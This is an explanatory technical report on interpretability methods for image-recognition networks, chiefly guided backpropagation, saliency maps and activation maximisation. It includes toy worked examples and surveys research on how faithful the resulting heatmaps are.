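# Guided backpropagation, class activation maps and DeepDream: what they show about a neural network and how far they can be trusted

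## What do activation maximisation and saliency maps compute?

Guided backpropagation, class activation maps (CAM) and DeepDream are ways of making pictures from the inner workings of an image-recognition network. Researchers published them between 2014 and 2016, soon after convolutional neural networks became the usual tool for labelling photographs. Such a network learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and a person can tell almost nothing from the weights alone about how it labels a photograph of a gazelle "gazelle". Guided backpropagation and CAM produce heatmaps, which mark the parts of a photograph said to matter for the network's response. DeepDream alters the photograph to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already detects in it.

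The methods in this report build on two older ones, activation maximisation and the saliency map. Both work by calculating how much a number inside the network changes when the pixels of the image change.

### The parts of a convolutional classifier

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs one score per class. It does most of its computation in convolutional layers. Each of these has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The results form a grid called the filter's feature map, or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. Each value in the grid is the output of one unit. Filters in the next layer slide over these feature maps, so later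 layers respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in one well-known network, GoogLeNet, from edges to textures, then to patterns and finally to parts of objects.

The network also applies simpler operations between the convolutions. The ReLU function, max(0, t), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer computes each class's raw score, or logit, as a weighted sum of its inputs. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

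Neural networks are trained using gradients. The gradient of a number with respect to some set of quantities is the list of rates at which the number changes as each quantity changes slightly. Backpropagation computes these rates with the chain rule, starting at the output and working back through the layers. Training uses the rates for the weights, but a researcher can also hold the weights fixed and continue the same calculation back to the pixels.

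*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the rule for each kind of layer in this backward pass. At a convolution, the signal goes through the same filter, flipped. At a max-pooling step, it goes entirely to the position that held the largest value. At a ReLU, it passes only if the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass was positive, whether the signal itself is positive or negative. Guided backpropagation differs only in that the signal's sign also matters at a ReLU.

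### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy network with two pixels, three hidden units and two classes, A and B, shows all of this in figures. Let the input be x = (1, 2). The hidden units first compute

- h1 = x1 + x2 = 3
- h2 = x2 − x1 = 1
- h3 = x1 − 2·x2 = −3

and the ReLU turns these into a = (3, 1, 0). The logits are

- A = 2·a1 − a2 + a3 = 5
- B = a1 − 3·a2 + 2·a3 = 0

so the network chooses class A.

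To compute the gradient of A, the backward pass starts with the weights that connect A to the hidden units: 2, −1 and 1. Unit 3 was off, so its ReLU sets its signal to zero, leaving (2, −1, 0). Unit 1 has a weight of 1 on both pixels, so it contributes 2 to each. Unit 2 has weights of −1 and 1. Multiplying these by its signal of −1 gives 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. Adding the contributions gives a gradient of (3, 1). For B, the same steps start from (1, −3, 0) and give (4, −2).

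As a check, raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 increases A from 5 to 5.3, three times the change in x1. The factor of 3 is the sum of 2 through unit 1, which counts in favour of A, and 1 through unit 2, which counts against A. A larger x1 weakens unit 2, and this also raises A.

### Activation maximisation: searching for an input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what a unit deep inside a network had come to represent. One way to find out is to collect the training images that excite the unit most. They saw two difficulties with that: somebody has to decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and perhaps only some part of each image caused the response. They proposed to search over all possible inputs instead. With the weights fixed, they looked for

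x* = the x that maximises h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's value before its nonlinearity and ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the overall size of the input. The search is gradient ascent. It starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of h with respect to the pixels, moves the pixels a little in that direction, rescales them to the permitted size and repeats until h stops growing. Erhan and colleagues named the technique activation maximisation.

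They tried activation maximisation on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For units in the third layer, they ran the search from nine random starting points, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a function this complicated need not have a single peak. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer settled on one pattern.

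Simonyan and colleagues carried the method over to a much larger convolutional network, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1000 classes from the ImageNet collection. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty and searched for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S is the logit of the chosen class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. The choice of the logit matters. The probability of "dog" can go up merely because the logit for "cat" went down, so a search on probabilities may spend its effort on suppressing other classes. Simonyan and colleagues tried probabilities too and got poorer pictures.

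For example, unit 2 of the toy network has the value x2 − x1, so its gradient is (−1, 1) everywhere. The search does not use the original input (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), one step of size 0.5 leads to (−0.5, 0.5) and raises h2 from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, the steps could continue forever. With λ = 0.5, they converge on (−1, 1), a dark first pixel beside a bright second one, which is the unit's weights drawn as an image. Erhan and colleagues point out that this holds for any first-layer unit. Deeper units can't be drawn so simply, so the search is more useful for them.

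The penalty matters on real networks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that plain ascent on the pixels produces an image full of fine-grained, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. Much of the later work on the method tries to keep these patterns out by blurring, shifting the image at random between steps, or restricting the search to images that resemble photographs. Adding more of these restrictions makes the picture look more natural, but it also makes it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the restrictions. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, combined random shifts, scalings and rotations with a search over the image's frequencies. They tested this on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes patches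 of the image as tokens linked by attention. Maximising the logit for "ladybird" produced red and black spots in all four, though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse.

A single optimised image can also mislead. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they made the search produce several different images, some had no eyes. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, and the real images that strongly activated it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

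### Saliency maps: differentiating at one image

The second method of Simonyan and colleagues starts from a particular photograph. Their reasoning begins with a classifier that is just a weighted sum of pixels, S(I) = w·I + b. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to a given image I0 a weighted sum approximates it:

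S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w the gradient of S at I0.

This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and w is the saliency map, which takes one backward pass to compute. To draw it, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines the map as the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel.

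Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a competition on locating objects in ImageNet photographs. They took the brightest pixels in each map as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest as a sample of the background's, and a standard segmentation program used these samples to separate the object from the background. Their five guesses did not include the true object's box in 46.4% of cases, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which had learned from marked object positions. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on whole-image labels, and it links the maps to where objects are. But much of it came from the segmentation program, which Simonyan and colleagues added because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

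For the toy network, the saliency map of A at x = (1, 2) is (3, 1), and that of B is (4, −2), or (4, 2) in absolute value. B can have larger entries even though its logit is 0 and A's is 5, because a gradient measures how fast a score would change, not its current value. A common variant multiplies each gradient by its pixel's value, which gives (3, 2) for A and (4, −4) for B. These entries add up to the logits, 5 and 0, but only because the toy network has no constant terms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the entries of the plain gradient need not add up to the score.

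The survey also describes a more awkward failing, in which a very important feature can get a gradient near zero because the score is flat around the given image. Unit 3 in the toy network is a small example. It is off at (1, 2), so it contributes nothing to either gradient, but if x2 fell to 0, it would turn on and add 1 to A and 2 to B.

### What a unit responds to, and what a score is sensitive to

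Olah and colleagues call the first kind of inquiry feature visualisation and the second attribution. Feature visualisation generates examples to show what a part of a network responds to in general. Attribution takes one example and assigns each part of it a share in one output. The saliency map is a form of attribution, although strictly it measures sensitivities, not shares. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) similarly grouped saliency maps, guided backpropagation and CAM as methods that trace an output back through the network, and placed activation maximisation separately, among methods that construct an input.

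| Method | What it is meant to show | Starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | What a unit or class responds to in general | Noise or a blank image | A synthetic image |
| Saliency map | Which pixels of this image a logit is sensitive to | A given image | Heatmap, pixel by pixel |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels of this image matter to a unit or class | A given image | Heatmap, pixel by pixel |
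| CAM and its generalisation Grad-CAM | Which regions of this image count towards a class | A given image | Coarse heatmap |
| DeepDream | What a layer responds to, brought out in this image | A given image | An altered image |

DeepDream falls between the two groups. It runs gradient ascent on pixels, as activation maximisation does, but it starts from a photograph, which influences the resulting image.

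A useful term for judging all of these pictures is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computed, regardless of how convincing it looks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) similarly says that highlighted features should be those the model actually uses. A heatmap that outlines a dog is unfaithful if the label depended on the grass, and you can't detect this by looking at the heatmap alone.

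A heatmap is class-sensitive if it changes with the class it is computed for. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of an image with a monkey and a spoon, where the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. A class-sensitive map is not necessarily faithful, but a map that looks the same for every class can hardly explain why the network preferred one of them. The way a map is drawn can also hide differences. In the toy network, the gradients (3, 1) and (4, −2) differ in whether a brighter second pixel helps. Dropping the signs and scaling the largest entry to 1 turns them into (1, 0.33) and (1, 0.5), which removes most of the difference.

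### Why real saliency maps look noisy

The saliency map of a real photograph is usually noisy. Smilkov and colleagues show a map for a gazelle in which bright specks are scattered over the whole picture and only roughly concentrated on the animal. Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, so the specks are not arithmetic errors. Either the network's score depends on scattered pixels, or the derivative at a single point is a poor guide to what the score depends on.

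Smilkov and colleagues favoured the latter. In a network built from ReLUs, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. In the toy network, lowering x2 from 1.1 to 0.9 while x1 stays at 1 barely changes the logit of B, from 1.8 to 1.9. But it switches unit 2 off, and B's gradient jumps from (4, −2) to (1, 1), so the second pixel changes from evidence against B to evidence for it. In a large image classifier, Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for one pixel fluctuated widely along a path between two images that no human could tell apart, even though the network classified correctly throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the saliency maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The averaged maps look cleaner, but Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to score them against.

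The jumps get worse as networks get deeper. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proved that in a plain ReLU network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. After 24 layers, the gradient plotted against the input looks like white noise. In networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, and with suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only as 1/√L. The proof covers networks with random weights before training. The researchers expect training to reduce the effect, but the proof doesn't establish how much of it remains in a trained classifier.

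Max-pooling also adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, because it sends the whole backward signal to one position and none to its neighbours. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured fine-grained variation in the gradient layer by layer in ResNet50, a widely used network with skip connections, and found a jump at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar pattern, so it probably comes from the architecture rather than from training. They then filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and used the rest to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, which suggests that much of the speckle carries little information.

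Other results suggest that the noise comes from the network itself. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) trained a network on small photographs after replacing the upper left corner of each with random pixels. The corner could not help with the task, yet the saliency maps were not blank there. A nonzero derivative in the corner means that the logit responds to the corner, so the maps correctly show that the network is sensitive to an irrelevant region. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, but their own hypothesis, that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs along with relevant ones, is consistent with the maps being accurate.

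Training can also change a network's saliency maps. Adversarial training exposes a network to images altered, within a small limit, to cause the most error. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) compare versions of ResNet50. The ordinary version gives noisy maps, while the adversarially trained ones give sparse maps, with most pixels near zero. The maps are drawn the same way, so the difference must come from the networks. For networks with a single hidden layer, they prove a result in the limit where the data and number of units grow and the permitted alterations shrink. In that limit, a closely related form of training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that balances simplicity against a small sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Penalising such sums is known to push many entries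 to zero.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, reach a similar view by altering the ReLU. They trained otherwise identical networks on several image collections, rounding off the ReLU's kink to varying degrees, and found that smoother functions gave smoother saliency maps. They conclude that the noise reflects a real dependence of the network on fine detail. This seems to conflict with the filtering experiment of Muzellec and colleagues, but both may be partly right. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. For example, the derivative of sin(ωt) is ω·cos(ωt), so the amplitude of a ripple is multiplied by its frequency. A real dependence on fine detail could therefore contribute little to the score and still dominate the map.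 Nobody has established how much of the noise comes from each source, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features or comes from the method.

This dispute affects how to read any cleaned-up map. Removing the specks loses nothing if they are artefacts, but if they are part of what the network computes, SmoothGrad's average is a map of a different, smoother function. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a gap between that function and the network's own, which grows as more detail is removed. They count guided backpropagation's removal of negative gradients and Grad-CAM's use of only part of the network as other ways of making a map cleaner but less faithful to the network.

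## How does guided backpropagation alter the gradient?

Guided backpropagation sends a signal back to the pixels, as when computing a saliency map, but handles it differently at each ReLU. This difference comes from an earlier method, the deconvolutional network (deconvnet), which was designed to run a network in reverse.

### The deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what in an image had caused a particular unit to respond. They ran the image through a trained network, chose one activation in some layer and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then worked back to the pixels, repeating three steps at each layer:

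1. **Unpool.** Nothing can fully reverse max-pooling, because it discards values. But the forward pass can record where each largest value was. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The deconvnet puts each value back in its recorded position and fills the other positions with zeros.
2. **Rectify.** The deconvnet sets negative values to zero. Feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a reconstruction of one should not be negative either.
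3. **Filter.** The deconvnet applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

For each feature map they studied, they took the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images and placed the reconstructions beside the original patches. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to patches that seemed to have little in common. The reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

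They also tested whether the reconstructions pointed to the right place by sliding a grey square over an image and recording the feature map's activity. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction. This is direct evidence that the deconvnet can locate what excites a feature map, though they showed the test on only three images.

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that the deconvnet is almost the same as backpropagation. Both treat convolutions and max-pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLU.

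### A network with no switches

Guided backpropagation came out of research on network design. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) asked which parts of a convolutional network are unnecessary. They replaced max-pooling with convolutions whose filters move two pixels at a time, which shrink the feature maps as pooling does. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network without pooling had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.74% for the pooling network they started from. They then trained a network with 12 convolutional layers on ImageNet. Its top-ranked class was wrong for 41.2% of the validation images, about the same as for a well-known 2012 network with six times as many weights.

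A network without pooling has no switches to record. Switches come from one particular image, so a deconvnet that didn't need them could show what a unit responds to in general. This worked for the first three layers, but reconstructions from higher layers had no sharp or recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explain that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a unit in a high layer responds to many variations, and no single image represents them all. A reconstruction from a high layer therefore needs information from a particular image.

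Even without pooling, ordinary backpropagation depends on the image, because the gradient passes only through the ReLUs that the image switched on. Springenberg and colleagues kept this rule and also set negative signals to zero on the way back, as the deconvnet does. They called the combination guided backpropagation because the signal from the higher layers gives extra guidance on what to let through.

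### Three rules for a ReLU

Let z be the value entering a ReLU on the forward pass, and let R be the signal arriving from the layer above on the backward pass. The expression 1[z > 0] equals 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The formulas in the table below are equivalent to those in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). The last two columns show the results for the toy network at x = (1, 2).

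| Method | Signal sent on | Blocked where | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1[z > 0] · R | The forward input was negative | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |
| Deconvnet | 1[R > 0] · R | The returning signal is negative | (3, 0) | (3, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R | Either is negative | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

The three hidden units had forward inputs of 3, 1 and −3. For class A, the backward signals reaching them are 2, −1 and 1. The plain gradient blocks the third signal because unit 3 was off. The deconvnet blocks the second because it is negative but lets the third through, so a unit that added nothing to the score still affects the picture. Guided backpropagation blocks both, leaving only the signal of 2 at unit 1. That unit has a weight of 1 on each pixel, so the result is (2, 2).

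For class B, the returning signals are 1, −3 and 2. Guided backpropagation again keeps only the first and gives (1, 1). Heatmaps are often scaled so that the largest entry is 1, and with that scaling the guided pictures for A and B are identical. The plain gradients differ even in sign, because a brighter second pixel raises the score for A and lowers the score for B. This difference comes from unit 2, which counts against both classes but three times as strongly against B. Guided backpropagation removes unit 2's signal in both cases. In a larger network, many more signals would remain, and the pictures for two classes would match only if those signals had the same proportions.

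The guided result is also not a rate of change. Raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 lowers the logit of B from 0 to −0.2, as the plain gradient of −2 predicts, but the guided entry for that pixel is +1. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge in a caption that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation compute an "imputed version" of the gradient, not a true one.

### What dropping the negative signals removes

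Springenberg and colleagues drop negative signals because these belong to units that reduce the activation being visualised. This makes sense if the aim is to show what excites a unit. However, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes, the picture can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively to the output.

It can also miss inputs that count in favour. In the toy network, 1 of the 3 in A's plain gradient for the first pixel came from weakening unit 2, and guided backpropagation discards this indirect support. *Learning Important Features* has an example in which nothing remains. A simplified version has one input x and the score

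y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

As x rises from 0 to 1, so does the score, and the plain gradient is 1 throughout. But the signal returning to the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and assigns x zero. Above x = 1 the score is flat, so the plain gradient is also zero. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes such failures as violations of the sensitivity axiom, which requires an input to receive a nonzero attribution if changing it alone from a reference value changes the output. It reports that plain gradients, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all violate this axiom.

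Guided pictures can still contain negative values, because there is no ReLU between the pixels and the first layer's filters to remove them in the last step back to the image. For example, the guided result for unit 2 itself is (−1, 1). Some versions of the method remove these values too. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses one to explain how a network judges which way up a photograph is. This variant sets negative derivatives to zero before each step down. The resulting map has many more zeros than the plain gradient, because a pixel appears only if it provides positive evidence all the way up the network.

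### The experiments of 2014

Springenberg and colleagues first applied guided backpropagation to units in the middle of their 12-layer network. For several filters in the sixth and ninth convolutional layers, they found the ten ImageNet patches that activated each filter most and showed the resulting image for each patch.

Springenberg and colleagues then compared plain backpropagation, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation on the highest layers. To give the deconvnet its switches, they replaced the trained network's two-pixel steps with 2-by-2 max-pooling. Guided backpropagation gave equally good pictures with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Even with switches, the deconvnet's pictures were less clear than those from guided backpropagation. They suggest this may be because the network had not been trained with pooling, which would make the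 comparison unfair to the deconvnet. As a control, they repeated the comparison on the last layer of Caffenet, a reference network that had used max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

The control makes it unlikely that the late insertion of pooling explains the whole difference. But all of these comparisons were made by eye, often on only four images. The experiments show that guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures and works without switches. They did not test whether the pictures were faithful, for example by covering the highlighted parts and recording the unit's response, as Zeiler and Fergus had done for the deconvnet.

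Some later comparisons were also visual. Grün and colleagues judged guided backpropagation the sharpest of the backward methods they tried on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) compared it with the plain gradient on ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They found that guided backpropagation gave fewer pixels high scores and made the picture only slightly sharper.

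### What researchers have used it for

Guided backpropagation was originally used to find the pattern within a patch that excites a unit. Ten patches that strongly activate the same filter may share an object, a texture and a background, and a guided picture suggests which of these the filter is responding to. This addresses one difficulty Erhan and colleagues had with collecting the images that activate a unit most strongly, which is that only part of each image may have caused the response.

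Grün and colleagues used guided backpropagation to compare four networks on two photographs, of a wombat and a space shuttle, that all four had classified correctly. The networks' error rates on ImageNet ranged from 41.8% for AlexNet, the oldest, to 23.4% for ResNet-101. The more accurate the network, the more sharply its guided pictures focused on particular features. This may mean that better networks rely on more specific evidence. However, the networks also differ in depth and in how signals travel through them, which could also change the pictures, and two photographs aren't enough to separate these explanations.

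Guided backpropagation appeals to researchers in medicine and science because it shows fine detail, which the coarse maps of CAM and Grad-CAM lack. Guided Grad-CAM later combined the two kinds of map for this reason. The method can also take inputs other than photographs. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity and obtains a relevance score for each input value in the signal.

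The survey *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* lists several uses of guided backpropagation in medical imaging. In one, Gao and Noble used it in 2017 to locate the fetal heartbeat in ultrasound images, and found that the heatmaps stayed consistent when the heart's appearance, size, position and contrast varied. Böhle and colleagues found it less effective than other methods for showing signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The survey also gives accuracies of up to 99.0% for studies that used the method, but these figures describe the networks and not their heatmaps, because guided backpropagation doesn't classify anything.

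In *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes*, Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026) used guided backpropagation to look for something doctors did not already know. They trained a network, which combines convolutions with attention, on brain scans of 364 untreated patients with Parkinson's disease. It sorted the patients into four groups, according to whether they had apathy, problems with impulse control, both or neither. Its accuracy averaged about 90% in cross-validation, in which each patient's scan served once as test data.

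The researchers produced maps with guided backpropagation and with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The maps differed between groups in prefrontal, temporal and cerebellar regions. The researchers then took conventional measurements of the regions the maps had highlighted. Measures of shape and size, such as cortical thickness, did not differ significantly between the groups, but eight measures of texture differed between patients with both conditions and patients with neither.

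Checking a heatmap against separate measurements is better than judging it by eye. But here the regions and the measurements came from the same patients, only 23 of whom had both conditions, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and present the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

### Networks without ReLUs

The guided rule relies on the ReLU being either on or off, but many newer networks, including most vision transformers, use smoother functions such as SiLU and GELU. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes these as a value multiplied by a gate, z · g(z). The ReLU's gate is either 0 or 1, while the gate in SiLU and GELU rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases, so a unit with a negative input still passes on a small negative value.

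It is unclear how guided backpropagation should work with the SiLU, because the SiLU's slope can be negative. The slope is about 0.07 at z = −1 and about −0.09 at z = −2, so a positive signal that goes back through a unit with z = −2 comes out negative. Blocking negative signals before this step therefore gives a different result from blocking them after it. With a ReLU, whose slope is never negative, the order makes no difference.

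Ways of writing the rule that are equivalent with ReLU can also give different results with SiLU. Kim and colleagues show that in a ReLU network, guided backpropagation passes a signal exactly when the unit's output times the signal is positive. With a SiLU, a negative output and a negative signal also have a positive product, so this version would pass a signal that separate tests for a positive output and a positive signal would block.

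Software usually leaves the problem to the user. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, according to its *attribution algorithms* documentation. On a network that uses only GELUs, its guided backpropagation therefore returns the plain gradient. Even in a ReLU network, Captum does not properly override ReLUs written as function calls instead of separate modules, according to its own warning.

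DeSaliNet, which Arras and colleagues identify as a reinvention of guided backpropagation under another name, handles unfamiliar layers differently. *Feature Representation Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Network using Two-stage Feature Transfer* (2018) explains that DeSaliNet has backward rules only for convolutions, max-pooling and ReLUs, and passes the signal unchanged through any other layer. The same GELU network would therefore give different pictures under the two implementations. Even in networks with ordinary ReLUs, the guided rule can be applied to every ReLU or only to those in the convolutional layers, and Arras and colleagues tried both.

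## Does guided backpropagation explain the decision or redraw the image?

A picture computed backwards from a unit depends on that unit and on what the forward pass recorded about the image, namely which ReLUs were on and which value was largest in each max-pooling window. If the picture depends mostly on this record, guided backpropagation can produce a sharp, recognisable image that reveals very little about the unit or class it is supposed to explain.

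### Changing the unit barely changes the picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi separated these two influences in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They ran an image through AlexNet, kept the forward record fixed, and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another random unit, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. They did this for the plain gradient, the deconvnet and their own DeSaliNet, which uses the guided rule. The choice of starting point barely changed the pictures, particularly in the last layer, where each unit stands for a class. They concluded that such pictures characterise individual units poorly, especially deep ones.

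Earlier pictures seemed so informative about units because Zeiler and Fergus, and later Springenberg and colleagues, made them from the images that excited a unit most. Such an image already shows what the unit responds to, before any backward pass. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise and updates the forward record at every step.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared eight versions of the backward pass to find out where the sharp edges come from. Edges appeared only when negative signals were set to zero on the way back. Blocking the signal at ReLUs that had been off in the forward pass made the picture much sharper, and the max-pooling switches helped only slightly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. If the strengths of the waves are scrambled but their positions (phases) are kept, the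 edges remain recognisable. The record from the forward pass similarly preserves where filters responded, but not how strongly.

The pictures were still useful for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate objects from backgrounds in 4276 ImageNet photographs, with the same segmentation program that Simonyan and colleagues had used. They scored each result by dividing the area it shared with the true object region by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, the guided rule scored 55.6% and the plain gradient 57.1%, compared with 48.3% for the deconvnet and 46.3% for a fixed blob. Fewer than half of the object categories were among the classes the network had been trained on. The guided picture therefore shows where the network has found an object, but its crisper edges gave it no advantage over the plain gradient.

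### Why an untrained network redraws its input

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why the guided picture depends so little on the class. The analysis begins with a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about cats. If its guided picture shows a cat, the cat must come from the input image.

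Their network has three layers, counting the input and the output. The middle one is a convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, and the last connects every unit in the middle layer to every class. Let y be one patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects that filter's unit at this patch to the chosen class. The guided signal returning to the patch is

s = Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ) · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ.

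In words, every filter that fires on the patch and counts in favour of the class adds a copy of itself to the picture. The argument then has four steps:

1. **The class weights become positive on average.** The weights vᵢ come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Setting the negative ones to zero raises their average to c/√(2π), about 0.4c, for every class.
2. **The filters that fire point towards the patch on average.** Any filter is the sum of a part along the patch and parts at right angles to it. The parts at right angles are as often positive as negative, so they cancel. The part along the patch does not cancel, because a filter fires only if this part is positive. Counting the filters that don't fire as zero, the average is about 0.4c in the direction of the patch.
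3. **The sum over filters gives back the patch.** The class weights are independent of the filters, so the two averages can be multiplied. For large N, s ≈ N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the patch's length as a vector.
4. **The patches add up to the image.** Away from the borders, every pixel belongs to about the same number of overlapping patches. If the patches also have similar lengths, adding them back in their places gives the original image, up to an overall scale.

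The chosen class does not appear in the result.

A small example shows how the guided rule differs from the plain gradient. The patch is (2, 1), and the eight filters are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and their opposites. The four that fire are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Class A gives these four the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and class B gives them the same weights with the signs reversed. The plain gradients are therefore exact opposites, (−1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B. The guided rule keeps only the filters with positive weights for each class, which gives (1, 1) for A and (2, 0) for B. Both results point within 27 degrees of the patch, even though they come from entirely different filters. With thousands of random filters, both would point almost exactly in the patch's direction.

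For the plain gradient, the class weights keep their signs and average to zero, so the sum is random noise. Nie and colleagues show that a trace of the image survives in the statistics of this noise but is far too weak to see. A deconvnet without pooling also produces noise. Its class weights are positive on average, but it includes the filters that did not fire, so the filters average to zero. Guided backpropagation redraws the image because its class weights are positive on average and it leaves out the filters that did not fire.

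### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a large number of small filters whose weights are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. Each extra weight in a filter adds another direction in which the random parts have to cancel, so many more filters are needed when they are larger. A colour filter of 7 by 7 pixels has 147 weights, while a unit connected to a whole colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

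Nie and colleagues credit Leon Sixt with finding an error in the proof. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) support the conclusion by proving a similar theorem in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Their theorem doesn't require Gaussian weights, only weights that are equally likely to point in any direction.

They tested this on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. With non-Gaussian weights that favoured no direction, the guided pictures were about as close to the input as with Gaussian weights. When each weight came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, the pictures were much further from the input and their colours were distorted. This suggests that the symmetry of the weights matters, not their Gaussian shape.

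### Tests on untrained networks

Nie and colleagues tested their predictions with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet gave noise. In a fully connected network with 4096 hidden units, all three gave noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network and gradually added hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units, its guided picture was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The small filters therefore do much to make guided pictures clear.

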